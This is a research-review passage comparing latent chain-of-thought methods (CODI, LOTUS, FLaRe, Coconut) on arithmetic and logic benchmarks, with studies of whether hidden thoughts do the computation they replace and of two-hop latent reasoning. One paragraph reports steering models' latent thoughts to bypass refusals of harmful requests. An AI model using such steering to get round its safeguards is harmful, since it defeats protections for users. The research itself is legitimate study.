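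With GPT-2, CODI reached 43.7% accuracy on GSM8K, almost the same as with written steps. Without the extra loss that connects hidden steps to written ones, it reached only 24.5%, although it could still write out steps well. Learning to write steps therefore did little by itself to improve hidden reasoning. Shen and colleagues also had to leave the last step out of the teacher's text. With that step included, the teacher could copy its result, and the student's accuracy fell to 31.7%.

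Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, trained each latent thought to encode one step of the written solution. Coconut's training becomes unstable with too many thoughts, and in one failed model they found that the thoughts had become nearly identical and encoded numbers but hardly any operators such as plus or minus. They added a second model, a decoder, which has to write out the k-th step from the k-th thought alone. They used its errors to train both the thoughts and the decoder, then discarded the decoder after training. This raised Coconut's accuracy with GPT-2 from 36.6% to 44.8%, above the 42.7% they measured for written steps. Larger models still did much better with written steps. Llama 3.1 8B scored 71.7% with written steps and 64.1% with CODI plus a decoder.

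### LOTUS

Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, closed most of that gap in a model with 3 billion parameters. Their method, LOTUS, adds six blocks of latent positions after the question. Each block has 25 positions in the Llama models and 13 in GPT-2. The positions start from learned vectors E, which are the same for every question. The model reads the question once and then runs all its layers over the blocks six times:

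h⁽ᵗ⁾ = f(E + h⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾, question)

Here f is the whole pretrained model and h⁽ᵗ⁾ contains the vectors for all the latent positions after loop t. Each loop updates all the positions in parallel, so six loops replace the roughly 28 tokens in an average written solution.

During training, each block has to represent one written step. In one GSM8K problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The written steps are "16 − 3 − 4 = 9" and "9 × 2 = 18". After the last loop, the first position in the first block should predict the first token of the first equation, the next position should predict the next token, and so on. The second block does the same for the second equation. The predictions come from the model's own output head, the part that normally turns a top-layer vector into token probabilities. The full loss is

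answer loss + 0.05 × (average of −log P(Tᵢⱼ | hᵢⱼ⁽⁶⁾))

where Tᵢⱼ is the j-th token of step i. In use, the model doesn't turn these vectors into words. It goes straight on to write the answer, using the vectors as context.

Fan and colleagues use written solutions in training in two other ways. They start from a model they have already trained to write its steps, and they follow a staged curriculum like Coconut's, which turns one more step into a latent block in each epoch.

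With Llama 3.2 3B, reasoning this way took 133 milliseconds per problem, compared with 339 for writing it out. The table shows accuracy in percent. The LOTUS figures are averages over three training runs, and Wei and colleagues reported the other figures.

| Model | Method | GSM8K | GSM-Hard | MultiArith | SVAMP | Average of last three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Answers only | 19.1 | 4.3 | 41.1 | 16.4 | 20.6 |
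| GPT-2 | CODI | 42.0 | 9.4 | 93.0 | 41.7 | 48.0 |
| GPT-2 | CODI with decoder | 42.6 | 9.4 | 92.8 | 42.6 | 48.3 |
| GPT-2 | LOTUS | 44.1 | 9.5 | 92.4 | 41.8 | 47.9 |
| GPT-2 | Written steps | 42.7 | 9.0 | 85.0 | 41.6 | 45.2 |
| Llama 1B | Answers only | 28.8 | 6.3 | 50.3 | 26.7 | 27.8 |
| Llama 1B | CODI | 52.7 | 11.9 | 95.0 | 60.6 | 55.8 |
| Llama 1B | CODI with decoder | 56.1 | 12.7 | 96.2 | 61.5 | 56.8 |
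| Llama 1B | LOTUS | 57.3 | 12.7 | 98.3 | 60.9 | 57.3 |
| Llama 1B | Written steps | 58.4 | 13.9 | 96.7 | 65.7 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3B | Answers only | 38.3 | 9.5 | 88.7 | 52.9 | 50.4 |
| Llama 3B | CODI | 60.8 | 14.3 | 98.7 | 73.3 | 62.1 |
| Llama 3B | CODI with decoder | 62.3 | 14.6 | 98.8 | 74.9 | 62.8 |
| Llama 3B | LOTUS | 70.0 | 16.0 | 99.9 | 75.7 | 63.9 |
| Llama 3B | Written steps | 71.5 | 17.0 | 98.3 | 71.0 | 62.1 |

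At 3B, LOTUS is 1.5 points behind written steps on GSM8K and 1.8 points ahead on average across the other three tests. Those three tests are very different, so the higher average may not mean that hidden steps transfer better than written ones.

### What the other datasets change

GSM-Hard keeps the wording of the GSM8K test problems but replaces many of the numbers with much larger ones. In its version of the problem about the ducks, Janet bakes with 4,933,828 eggs a day, and the correct answer is a loss of $9,867,630. The solution still has the same number of steps. GSM-Hard mainly tests arithmetic with large numbers, and partly tests whether a model will give an absurd answer when it is correct.

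SVAMP changes the wording and structure of very simple problems. The problems need at most two operations, and about 1.2 steps on average. Many include numbers that aren't needed for the answer. In one, there are 87 oranges in 93 groups and 290 bananas in 2 groups, and the solver only has to find the size of each group of bananas.

MultiArith problems need two or more operations but are otherwise easy. For example, if 64 students try out for a team, 36 are not picked, and the rest form 4 groups, how many students are in each group? Llama 3B solved 89% of these problems after training on answers alone.

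Most GSM8K-Aug problems take two to four steps. None of the three collections was built to need more, and SVAMP problems clearly need fewer. So these results test how well the methods handle unfamiliar wording and larger numbers, but not depth extrapolation.

### Taking the average apart

LOTUS's lead at 3B comes almost entirely from SVAMP, where it is 4.7 points ahead of written steps. It is 1.6 points ahead on MultiArith, but both methods score close to 100% there, which leaves little room for a difference. On GSM-Hard it is one point behind.

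The SVAMP result is weak evidence that hidden steps are generally better. At 1B, LOTUS was 4.8 points behind written steps on SVAMP. At 3B, plain CODI also beat written steps on SVAMP, although it was more than 10 points worse on GSM8K. Shen and colleagues suggest that models trained on written steps overfit more, since GPT-2 got 99.1% of its training problems right with written steps and 81.5% with CODI. That might explain why CODI did well on other datasets with GPT-2, but they did not test models larger than 1B. Another possibility is that a model trained to write two to four equations sometimes writes an extra one when a problem needs only one.

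The comparison also depends on how well the researchers trained the baseline. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos, 2026) reports that a 3B Llama model with written steps scores 72.4% on GSM8K, 20.8% on GSM-Hard, 98.3% on MultiArith and 73.4% on SVAMP. The last three scores average 64.2%, slightly above LOTUS's average.

GSM-Hard is the more useful comparison because it changes little except the numbers. In the table, every method with Llama 3B, including answer-only training, keeps between 23% and 25% of its GSM8K accuracy on GSM-Hard. On these figures, larger numbers reduce every method's accuracy by about the same proportion, and LOTUS trails on GSM-Hard because it was already slightly behind on GSM8K. Fan and colleagues also trained LOTUS and the written-steps method on solutions in full sentences. Accuracy on GSM8K was almost the same,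 at 68.4% for written steps and 68.1% for LOTUS, but on GSM-Hard it was 18.3% and 16.3%. This suggests that hidden steps work slightly less well with large numbers. A possible reason is that LOTUS predicts all the tokens of a step at once, whereas a model that writes its steps can use the first part of a long number when producing the rest.

### Six blocks for six steps

Fan and colleagues chose six blocks because 99% of the solutions have at most six steps. LOTUS leaves any steps after the sixth in words, so its hidden reasoning, as designed, covers at most six steps.

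Within that limit, it needs most of its loops. Separate 3B models trained with two, four, five and six loops had accuracies of 14.6%, 52.6%, 68.1% and 70.0% on GSM8K. The two-loop model did much worse than one trained on answers alone, presumably because its answer depended on blocks it had too few loops to fill in correctly.

Running the six-loop model for a seventh loop gave 69.3%, which was no improvement. Kohli and colleagues' looped models used extra loops to follow longer chains, but this result doesn't show whether LOTUS can do the same, because nearly all GSM8K problems are finished within six steps and a seventh loop does not add a seventh block. Testing whether LOTUS can extrapolate would require longer problems and probably a version with a variable number of blocks.

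### Two other kinds of hidden step

FLaRe, a method from Ouali and colleagues, uses flow matching to produce hidden steps. One network learns to compress a written solution into a code of eight vectors, and another learns to turn the code back into text. A third model, given only the question, learns to start from random noise and move it in small steps towards a code for a solution, then answers from the code it reaches. In a second stage, this model generates several codes for each new question, and the researchers keep those that decode to a solution with the right answer as further training examples. They also train the model directly on its final answers.

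FLaRe did not transfer as well as written steps:

| Model | Method | GSM8K | GSM-Hard | MultiArith | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | FLaRe | 53.8 | 13.0 | 88.3 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Written steps | 59.7 | 17.0 | 98.3 | 61.6 |
| Llama 1B | FLaRe | 59.1 | 13.7 | 98.3 | 58.8 |
| Llama 1B | Written steps | 62.5 | 14.7 | 97.8 | 66.5 |
| Llama 3B | FLaRe | 65.2 | 15.2 | 99.4 | 66.2 |
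| Llama 3B | Written steps | 72.4 | 20.8 | 98.3 | 73.4 |

On SVAMP it trailed by 7 to 11 points. Ouali and colleagues think this is because nearly half of the SVAMP questions include irrelevant numbers, which are rare in the training data. LOTUS and CODI, trained on much the same problems, did better on SVAMP at 3B, so irrelevant numbers are not a problem for hidden steps in general.

Internalized models have also been tested on these datasets. Shen and colleagues report that GPT-2 with stepwise internalization scored 30.1% on GSM8K, 5.7% on GSM-Hard, 55.5% on MultiArith and 29.4% on SVAMP. Each score is between 58% and 70% of the accuracy with written steps, so the shortfall was not dramatically worse on the other datasets. In larger models, including Mistral 7B, the method was already much less accurate than written steps on GSM8K itself. Ouali and colleagues found that with Llama 3B the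 method scored 42.1% on GSM8K, three points above answer-only training, but 50.7% on SVAMP, six points below answer-only training.

### Which supervision makes latent steps effective

*What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Leong and colleagues, 2026) compared training signals one at a time, using GPT-2 and GSM8K. All the models started from a version of GPT-2 already trained to write out its steps.

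| What training corrects | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer only, no continuous thoughts | 18.7% |
| Answer only, six continuous thoughts | 18.3% |
| Answer, plus a decoder that writes each step from its thought | 18.2% |
| Staged replacement of written steps | 31.2% |
| Staged replacement, plus matching each thought to the average word vector of its step | 23.2% |
| Staged replacement, plus a decoder, one thought per step | 34.9% |
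| Staged replacement, plus a decoder, two thoughts per step | 39.1% |
| Written steps | 43.1% |

As with Coconut, continuous thoughts did not help when the training loss covered only the answer. The gradients mostly reached the first thought, so later thoughts received little training. Continuous thoughts also helped little in a larger model, Llama 1B, which scored 33.8% with them, 33.0% without them and 60.2% with written steps.

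The third row is more surprising because accuracy did not improve even though the decoder gave every thought a target. Apparently, the model stored a description of each step without using it for the answer. The decoder helped only when combined with staged replacement, which makes the model use its early thoughts to predict the remaining steps.

The form of the target also mattered. Requiring a thought to match an average of word vectors, which loses the order of the words, lowered accuracy by eight points. With a decoder, the step only has to be recoverable from the thought. Chen and colleagues trained a separate probe to reconstruct the written steps from finished models' thoughts. The models whose steps it could reconstruct best were generally also the most accurate.

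Ouali and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Across 66 versions of their compression network, how exactly the network could reproduce a solution had almost no relation to how often the vectors generated by the model decoded to the right answer. With 32 vectors instead of 8, reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 47% to 25%. The two results are compatible because the compression network makes its vectors from a finished solution, while the model has to produce them from the question alone, and more detailed vectors give it more to get right. Chen and colleagues measured what was in the vectors that the model produced.

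The LOTUS experiments give a rough estimate of how much a loss on individual step tokens helps. On GSM8K, Llama 3B reached 38.3% when trained on answers alone and 71.5% with written steps. LOTUS reached 63.3% without the token loss, 64.4% when CODI's matching at a single position replaced it, and 70.0% with it. The token loss therefore closed about four fifths of the gap remaining between LOTUS and written steps. The larger gain, from 38.3% to 63.3%, came without the token loss, but that version was apparently still trained with the staged curriculum, so it had also learned from written steps. These experiments can't separate the effect of the curriculum from that of the loops and the 150 extra positions.

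Fan and colleagues report these variations only for GSM8K, so their results do not show whether the token loss improves transfer. The best evidence on transfer comes from Wei and colleagues, who added their decoder to Coconut in Llama 1B. Accuracy rose from 63.3% to 87.7% on MultiArith and from 7.0% to 9.3% on GSM-Hard, but only from 43.7% to 43.9% on SVAMP. Closer supervision seems to have helped the model much more with carrying out several steps in a row than with unfamiliar wording. With GPT-2, though, the same change also raised accuracy on SVAMP by 4.5 points.

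Training on answers alone can still improve a model that has already learned from written steps. FLaRe's second stage used new questions with answers but no solutions, and it raised Llama 3B's accuracy by 2.7 points on GSM8K and 2.4 on SVAMP. This stage relied on a decoder trained on written solutions to check the hidden ones. Small models using continuous thoughts have learned graph search and parity from answers alone, but every method here that came close to the accuracy of written steps on word problems was trained on many worked solutions.

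## Whether hidden steps compute what they replace

A model trained on worked solutions may reach the right answers without carrying out those solutions in its hidden vectors, and a test on familiar problems might not show the difference. A model that has learned the procedure should still succeed when the surface features of a problem change, while one that relies on a shortcut should fail when the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Several studies have therefore examined what the hidden steps do, mostly in Coconut and CODI.

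### Reading a result is not the same as showing its use

Suppose Carmen takes 10 minutes to solve a crossword and 5 to solve a sudoku, and she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. A written solution calculates 30 minutes for the crosswords and 40 for the sudokus, then adds them to get 70. If the logit lens shows 30 in one continuous thought and 40 in another, the model may be about to add them, or it may have already worked out 70 while reading the question, so that nothing later depends on the 30 and 40.

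*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* shows that such readings can be misleading. The researchers trained GPT-2 with Coconut's curriculum but gave it pause tokens, which carry no result from one position to the next. On GSM8K, they could read correct intermediate results from the pause tokens more often than from CODI's thoughts, although the pause-token model solved 26% of the problems and CODI solved 42%. In every model, the decoded results also followed the order of the written steps much less closely at later steps. The same caution applies to LOTUS, because its training makes the written steps readable whether or not the answer depends on them.

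An intervention changes a thought but keeps the question the same. If researchers remove a thought and the answer stays the same, the model can reach it another way, though it may still use the thought when it is there. If the answer changes, either the thought mattered or an input unlike any in its training disrupted the model. Transplanting a thought from another problem is more informative, because researchers can work out beforehand what the new answer should be.

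### Logic questions answered without the thoughts

The same study removed all the thoughts from its finished GPT-2 models. The table shows accuracy before and after.

| Model | ProsQA | Thoughts removed | GSM8K | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, stages mixed | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
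| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |

On ProsQA, Coconut and CODI did not need their latent thoughts. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found this in GPT-2 and then tested three newer models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, where removing the thoughts lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. On GSM8K, Coconut lost most of its accuracy without the thoughts, except for the version whose training mixed in examples from other stages, which improved. That version may have gone back to writing its steps in words, since its 39% accuracy is close to the 42% that GPT-2 reached with written steps.

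Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, cut models' reasoning short at different points to see how much a model needs before its answer stops changing. With GPT-2 on GSM8K, written-step models needed 99% of their steps, while the latent models Coconut and CODI needed 69% and 54% of their thoughts. Written-step models needed 98% of their steps on ProsQA and 47% on ProntoQA, while the two latent models needed at most 4% of their thoughts on either dataset.

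They also trained single models that could answer directly, in written steps or with continuous thoughts, so that all three modes had the same training. On the two logic datasets, Coconut's thoughts gave no advantage over answering directly, and CODI's results were within 0.4 points of those from direct answers. This agrees with the earlier evidence that Coconut's gain on ProsQA comes from its curriculum.

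Removing the thoughts doesn't establish that the model is using a shortcut, though several of these studies call it one. GPT-2 might instead trace the route within its layers as it reads the question, which would be genuine implicit reasoning and would make the thoughts redundant. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that the final answer was already the most probable category before the first thought and stayed so throughout, whereas a model with written steps favoured the next category on the route until the last step. This shows that the model with hidden thoughts finds the answer early, but not how.

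### Noise, missing steps and arithmetic

*How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* describes a harsher test. After the model had finished its thoughts, the researchers added random noise, about 100 times as large as the original vector, to the last input before the answer. They did the same to the last written token in a model that wrote its steps. They tested Coconut, CODI, CODI with Wei and colleagues' decoder, and CoLaR, which trains each thought to match the average of several word vectors from the written solution. These are the results for Llama 1B:

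| Method | GSM8K | With noise | ProsQA | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 37.0% | 20.6% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| CODI | 55.6% | 27.5% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| CODI with decoder | 56.0% | 10.1% | 100.0% | 97.6% |
| CoLaR | 25.2% | 3.3% | 98.2% | 60.9% |
| Written steps | 61.7% | 0.0% | 90.6% | 0.4% |

Methods that tie each latent thought to a written step depended more on those thoughts. CODI still scored around 30% on GSM8K with no latent thoughts, close to the 30.1% that Dilgren and Wiegreffe got from a Llama 1B model trained only on answers. CODI seems to fall back on answering directly, which works for the easier problems.

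However, the figures for written steps exaggerate the contrast. Guessing would score about 50% on ProsQA, so a score of 0.4% means the noise stopped the model from giving a sensible answer, and we can infer little from that score about what the written steps contained.

The researchers also trained Coconut not to bypass its thoughts on ProsQA. They kept examples from earlier stages in the training data, and in those stages they corrected only the next step instead of everything up to the answer. With both changes, accuracy was 93.6% without noise and 4.4% with it. Either change alone left accuracy under noise above 93%. The bypass therefore comes from training and is not inherent in continuous thoughts. Because 4.4% is again far below guessing, the result shows that the model depends on its thoughts, but not that they contain the right steps. The researchers did not run the most useful test,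 which is whether the retrained model can follow longer routes.

*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* replaced one thought at a time with zeros in Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2, Llama 1B and Qwen3-4B. On GSM8K, several models changed 10% to 20% or more of their answers, depending on which of the six thoughts was zeroed. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, they mostly changed fewer than 10%. Coconut was generally more sensitive than CODI, and stronger base models changed fewer answers.

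The study then measured how much changing one step affected the answer the model would give if it stopped at each later step. With written steps, at least 60% of the measured influence ran from one step to the next. Continuous thoughts more often affected distant steps directly, and in Coconut early thoughts often had their main effect on the last thought. So even where the thoughts matter, they don't seem to pass results along in the order of the written solution. This isn't necessarily a fault. The 30 and 40 in Carmen's problem, for example, don't depend on each other, so a model can calculate them in either order.

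### Swapped thoughts and planted shortcuts

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim against continuous thoughts in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, concluding that Coconut's thoughts are placeholders. They fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on ProntoQA, then tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. Before each answer, they replaced the model's thoughts or written steps with those from a different question. Accuracy with written steps fell from 63–75% to 24–43%. Coconut's accuracy moved by at most 3.4 points, and 8–23% of its answers changed.

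The continuous thoughts clearly had little influence here, which is unsurprising given the task. The models had learned to use them only on ProntoQA, and nothing in that training would teach them to put useful information about law or chemistry into a vector. Many MMLU questions also need recall more than a chain of steps. The experiment shows that the use of continuous thoughts did not generalize to a new kind of question, but it is weak evidence about Coconut on tasks it was trained for.

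In another experiment, Zhang, Tang and colleagues tried to steer the same models' latent thoughts and written steps so that the models would treat a harmful request as harmless. With Llama 3 8B, this worked in 50% of cases for written steps and 5% for latent thoughts, but with Qwen 2.5 7B it worked in 12% and 10%. The experiment measured control over refusals rather than reasoning.

They also planted shortcuts in the training data for Llama 3 8B. In one version of MMLU, option C was correct in about 75% of the training questions, while the test questions were balanced. After Coconut training, about 70% of the model's wrong answers were C, compared with roughly 30% after training on the original data. In HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, they gave each training question an extra passage full of information about the correct answer. The trained model scored almost 100% when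 test questions had such a passage, 13% when they had none, and nearly zero when the passage was about a wrong answer. A model trained without the passages scored just over 60% in all three cases.

These are useful tests because the shortcut gives the wrong answer in some of them. But the researchers did not train a written-step model on the same data for the full length of time, and such a model might well have learned the same shortcuts. They point out that on HotpotQA, errors caused by the misleading passages rose from 20% after the first epoch, which used only written steps, to almost 100% after the second, which introduced thoughts. By then the model had also trained on the biased data for twice as long, so the thoughts may not have caused the increase. The researchers call their explanation of why Coconut relies on shortcuts largely speculative.

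### Where hidden steps do the arithmetic

The evidence is more favourable on arithmetic. Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched the ten most probable words for each thought for a complete correct solution, such as 30 and 40 before 70. They accepted numbers from the question as inputs to a step. When the model answered correctly, they found a solution 93% of the time for Coconut with GPT-2, and 65% to 71% of the time for Coconut with Llama 1B and both versions of CODI. When the model answered incorrectly, they found one 24% to 36% of the time. They found any of five solutions taken from other problems only 2% to 8% of the time, so searching many words does not alone explain the matches.

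They then checked the decoded steps by editing the question. If a thought seems to contain 10 × 3 = 30, changing the 3 to a 4 should change the decoded number to 40. On 460 problems chosen to suit this method, they could confirm a whole solution in 93% of Coconut GPT-2's correct answers when only one of three edits per step had to work, and in 67% when all three did. This shows that the decoded number follows the calculation, but not that the answer depends on it, because a by-product would also change with the question.

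*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* uses causal tracing to provide part of the missing evidence. The researchers ran a model on a different question but restored its thoughts from the original one. On GSM8K, this brought Coconut's and CODI's output closer to the original answer than restoring anything else did. On ProsQA, it had no effect. In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found that a CODI model stored the two intermediate values of three-step problems in the third and fifth of its six thoughts.

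Ding, Huang and Yang (2026), in *SCIT*, ran the most direct test of what the thoughts contain by moving them between problems. Suppose Alice has 7 red balls and 8 blue ones and gives away 2 red, which leaves 13 balls. In a second problem, 11 red balls remain. If the thoughts carry the number of red balls left, moving them from the second problem into the first should change the answer to 11 + 8 = 19. At each position, a transformer stores keys, which help attention decide where to look, and values, which hold what it retrieves. Ding and colleagues moved only the thoughts' values. In GPT-2 trained with CODI, the expected new answer then scored highest among a fixed set of candidates in almost every case.

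Moving the keys, or moving values from a problem that shared only the final answer, had much less effect. The thoughts must therefore have carried an intermediate quantity that later computation combined with the 8 in the question. With values from a random problem, the original answer ranked first only 21% of the time, so the model also needed the information in the values that were replaced.

This is strong evidence that hidden steps can replace written ones in a narrow case. All the problems had the same two-step form, with balls, books or coins, and only one trained model passed every part of the test. Models with 1 billion parameters behaved similarly on arithmetic. In models with 8 billion, transplanting the thoughts had no effect, but transplanting what the model had stored for the question changed nearly every answer. A larger model may have enough layers to do two steps of arithmetic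 while reading the question.

Longer chains of calculation might force a model to use its latent thoughts, but they might also be too hard for it. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) examined CODI on longer sequential calculations and, according to Dilgren and Wiegreffe's summary, found intermediate states only in tasks with fewer than three hops.

### Whether the thoughts search breadth-first

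Hao and colleagues saw signs of breadth-first search in Coconut's decoded probabilities, which first spread out and then narrowed. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* reproduced this pattern on ProsQA, but also found it in the pause-token model, which doesn't feed thoughts back. The mixed-stage version of Coconut, which does feed them back, showed the opposite pattern. The pattern therefore seems to come from the curriculum.

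The study of weak and strong supervision tested the idea on GSM8K, where Coconut does use its thoughts. The researchers used the version of Coconut that keeps earlier examples in training, which had raised GSM8K accuracy from 34% to 41%. They had GPT-2 produce one to five thoughts, then sampled the remaining written steps 100 times. For comparison, they fixed the same number of written steps and sampled the rest in the same way.

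| Steps already taken | Different answers, thoughts | Different answers, written | Any of 100 correct, thoughts | Any of 100 correct, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.4 | 9.3 | 82% | 62% |
| 2 | 25.5 | 6.6 | 79% | 55% |
| 3 | 21.8 | 4.2 | 76% | 48% |
| 4 | 17.7 | 2.4 | 70% | 46% |
| 5 | 15.8 | 1.4 | 69% | 44% |

Latent thoughts left many more candidate answers open than written steps did, as Hao and colleagues had argued. But the number of candidates fell as the model produced more thoughts. The researchers conclude that the model was discarding candidates, whereas a true breadth-first search would keep adding them.

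The shrinking alone isn't conclusive, because the number of new categories a breadth-first search reaches can also shrink. In the small graph about Tom, it reaches two, then three, then one. The fall from 82% to 69% is better evidence, because a complete search would not lose the correct answer along the way. Keeping more answers open also did not help the model choose between them. After five thoughts, the most common of the 100 answers was right 39% of the time, compared with 44% after five written steps, so some of the variety may just be uncertainty.

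*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* found a similar mixture on yes-or-no questions. One answer dominated from the first thought when the researchers scored both in the usual answer format, but a separate probe on the hidden vectors showed substantial support for both until the last thought. A vector can evidently retain an alternative that no longer has much effect on the output.

The evidence for breadth-first search is stronger in models trained from scratch. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained small transformers on a simplified ProsQA. Removing the models' thoughts cut accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8% with two layers and from 95.2% to 53.0% with eight. The thoughts also gave weight to several possible next categories. Removing them may also have disrupted the answer format, but these models certainly relied on them. Cheng and Zhang's transplants are stronger evidence, because they changed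 a small model's answers in the order expected from an outward search.

*MUX* (2026) builds the search into the training targets by making each latent token encode several words at once, and reports that one such token can carry out one step of a breadth-first search. A transformer can therefore learn to search this way, but there is no good evidence that the fine-tuned Coconut models searched this way on ProsQA.

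### Written steps can be bypassed too

Written steps are still not a reliable record of how a model reached its answer. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* cites earlier work in which written explanations left out the real reason for an answer, or contained steps with little effect on it. In the experiment with swapped steps, Llama 3 8B gave the same answer 47% of the time even with written reasoning from a different question. On ProntoQA, written-step models settled on their answer about halfway through their steps. Models that depend on written steps can also take shortcuts. Cheng and Zhang's written-step model, for example, chose its first step by counting arrows.

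### What a convincing test would combine

To test whether hidden steps do the intended work, researchers need to intervene on those steps and use problems on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. They could do this on ProsQA by combining two of Cheng and Zhang's methods. They would build graphs on which a model that counts arrows chooses the wrong category, and on those same graphs transplant a thought from a version in which the other category is correct.

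A model that counts arrows would fail on these graphs even if its answers depended on its thoughts. A model that finds the route while reading the question would answer correctly, but the transplant would not change its answer. Only a model that searches in its thoughts should both answer correctly and switch to the other category when the transplant is expected to cause this.

Cheng and Zhang came closest to this, using very small models trained from scratch. Ding and colleagues could predict the result of each transplant but did not use misleading problems. Zhang, Tang and colleagues used misleading problems but swapped thoughts only in models that had not been trained on those problems. A test of generalization would also need graphs with routes longer than any in training, and a model that writes its steps, trained on the same data and given the same test.

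## Whether large pretrained models show the same gap

Most of the models that failed to combine separately learned facts had twelve layers or fewer and were trained from scratch on invented facts. Large pretrained models have many more layers, and their training data is so large that it may include most well-known facts in many combinations. Both differences could help them combine facts without a scratchpad. Large models are also harder to test, because it is very hard to establish what their training data contains.

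### Right answers that need no reasoning

*Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (Press et al., 2023) proposed a measure called the compositionality gap. Among two-hop questions for which a model can state both facts separately, the gap is the share it still gets wrong, so failures caused by a missing fact don't count. If a model knows both facts behind 100 questions and answers 60 of them correctly, its gap is 40%. The paper reports a significant gap in several models.

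A small gap doesn't prove that a model combines facts, though. "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" is a two-hop question whose bridge is John Lennon, but many texts mention both "Imagine" and Yoko Ono, so a model could connect the two without identifying Lennon. Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore left out questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training (*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*). According to *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, memorized answers explain most, but not all, of the success that researchers had observed on real-world questions. The paper also cites an analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku that found circuits for both real two-hop reasoning and shortcuts.

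Large pretrained models seem to fail for a familiar reason. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran et al., 2024) found that they often identified the bridge entity but that later layers did not use it. The researchers copied a hidden vector from a later layer into an earlier one and let the model continue, so that the vector could reach the layers that store the next fact. For up to 66% of the questions a model had failed, at least one such substitution produced the right answer. This is an upper limit, because a question counted as rescued if any substitution worked, and in normal use nothing would indicate which one to make. But the procedure is close to what a looped transformer does, and its success suggests that the models often had the second fact but identified the bridge entity too late to retrieve that fact.

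### Teaching pretrained models invented facts

Testing models on invented facts rules out memorized answers. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, which first appeared as *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans made up 693 pairs of facts, such as "Russ's spouse is Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 of the pairs, the training data included both facts and the combined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", answered once with written steps and once directly. For the other 243, it included only the two facts. Each question and answer appeared in 30 wordings so that the models would learn the fact rather than just one way of stating it.

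The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on these data. All four learned the single facts and could combine the held-back ones when they wrote out their reasoning. When they had to answer directly, their accuracy was no better than chance. Llama and Qwen did not even assign the right city a higher probability, since their loss on the correct answers was about the same as on answers taken at random from other questions.

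This failure matches that of small transformers, but the training data may have made it more likely. The data had one combined question for every two atomic facts, a ratio of 0.5, compared with 7.2 in Wang and colleagues' main experiment. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that their ratio may have been too low for the models to learn to combine facts, but add that ordinary training text may not have a high ratio either.

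They also tested whether the facts were stored in the wrong order. If each fact sat in a random layer, the first would come before the second about half the time, so wrong ordering alone should still leave accuracy at around 50%, far above what they saw. They then controlled the order by training the first facts into layers 0 to 12 of Llama and the second facts into layers 12 to 24, but accuracy stayed near chance.

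This result differs from that of Zhang and colleagues, who repaired a small transformer by training its upper layers on the held-back facts, perhaps because the upper layers received different inputs. Zhang and colleagues fed in hidden vectors for the bridge entity partway up the network. In Llama, the upper layers learned where Hay was born from text that contained the word "Hay", but for the combined question they had to use a vector for Hay that the lower layers had retrieved when looking up Russ's spouse. Balesni and colleagues suspect that this is the problem, because a vector that works well for outputting a name may work badly for looking up the next fact. Fu and colleagues later demonstrated such a mismatch in a looped model, where converting the vector restored accuracy.

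An extra training objective that pushed Llama's layer 10 to represent the bridge didn't help either. The model learned to represent it for the training questions but not for new ones.

### New facts about people, old facts about the world

The models did much better when only one of the facts was invented. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B new facts about fictional people, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", and then asked questions that combined a new fact with a real one, such as who created Nadia's favorite programming language. They used 17 sets of invented facts and 63 kinds of question. The model recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the real ones. Without writing out its reasoning, it correctly answered about 20% of the questions that needed both.

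If the model had answered correctly whenever it knew both facts, its accuracy would have been around 64%, so it still failed on about two thirds of the questions it had the knowledge to answer. However, its 20% accuracy was clearly above chance, and it could not have learned from any text who created Nadia's favourite language, so it must have combined the facts internally.

Balesni and colleagues found this surprising and left the explanation to future work. Later experiments with small transformers offer an explanation. A held-back fact could often serve as the first lookup but almost never as the second, because the model can use a fact in the second lookup only if it has already used it there. In Balesni and colleagues' experiments, the new fact always came first, and the second fact was about a well-known thing like Scala, which the model had probably met in many contexts before, including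 some where it had to work out that the subject was Scala. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* found the same asymmetry for facts learned after the main training.

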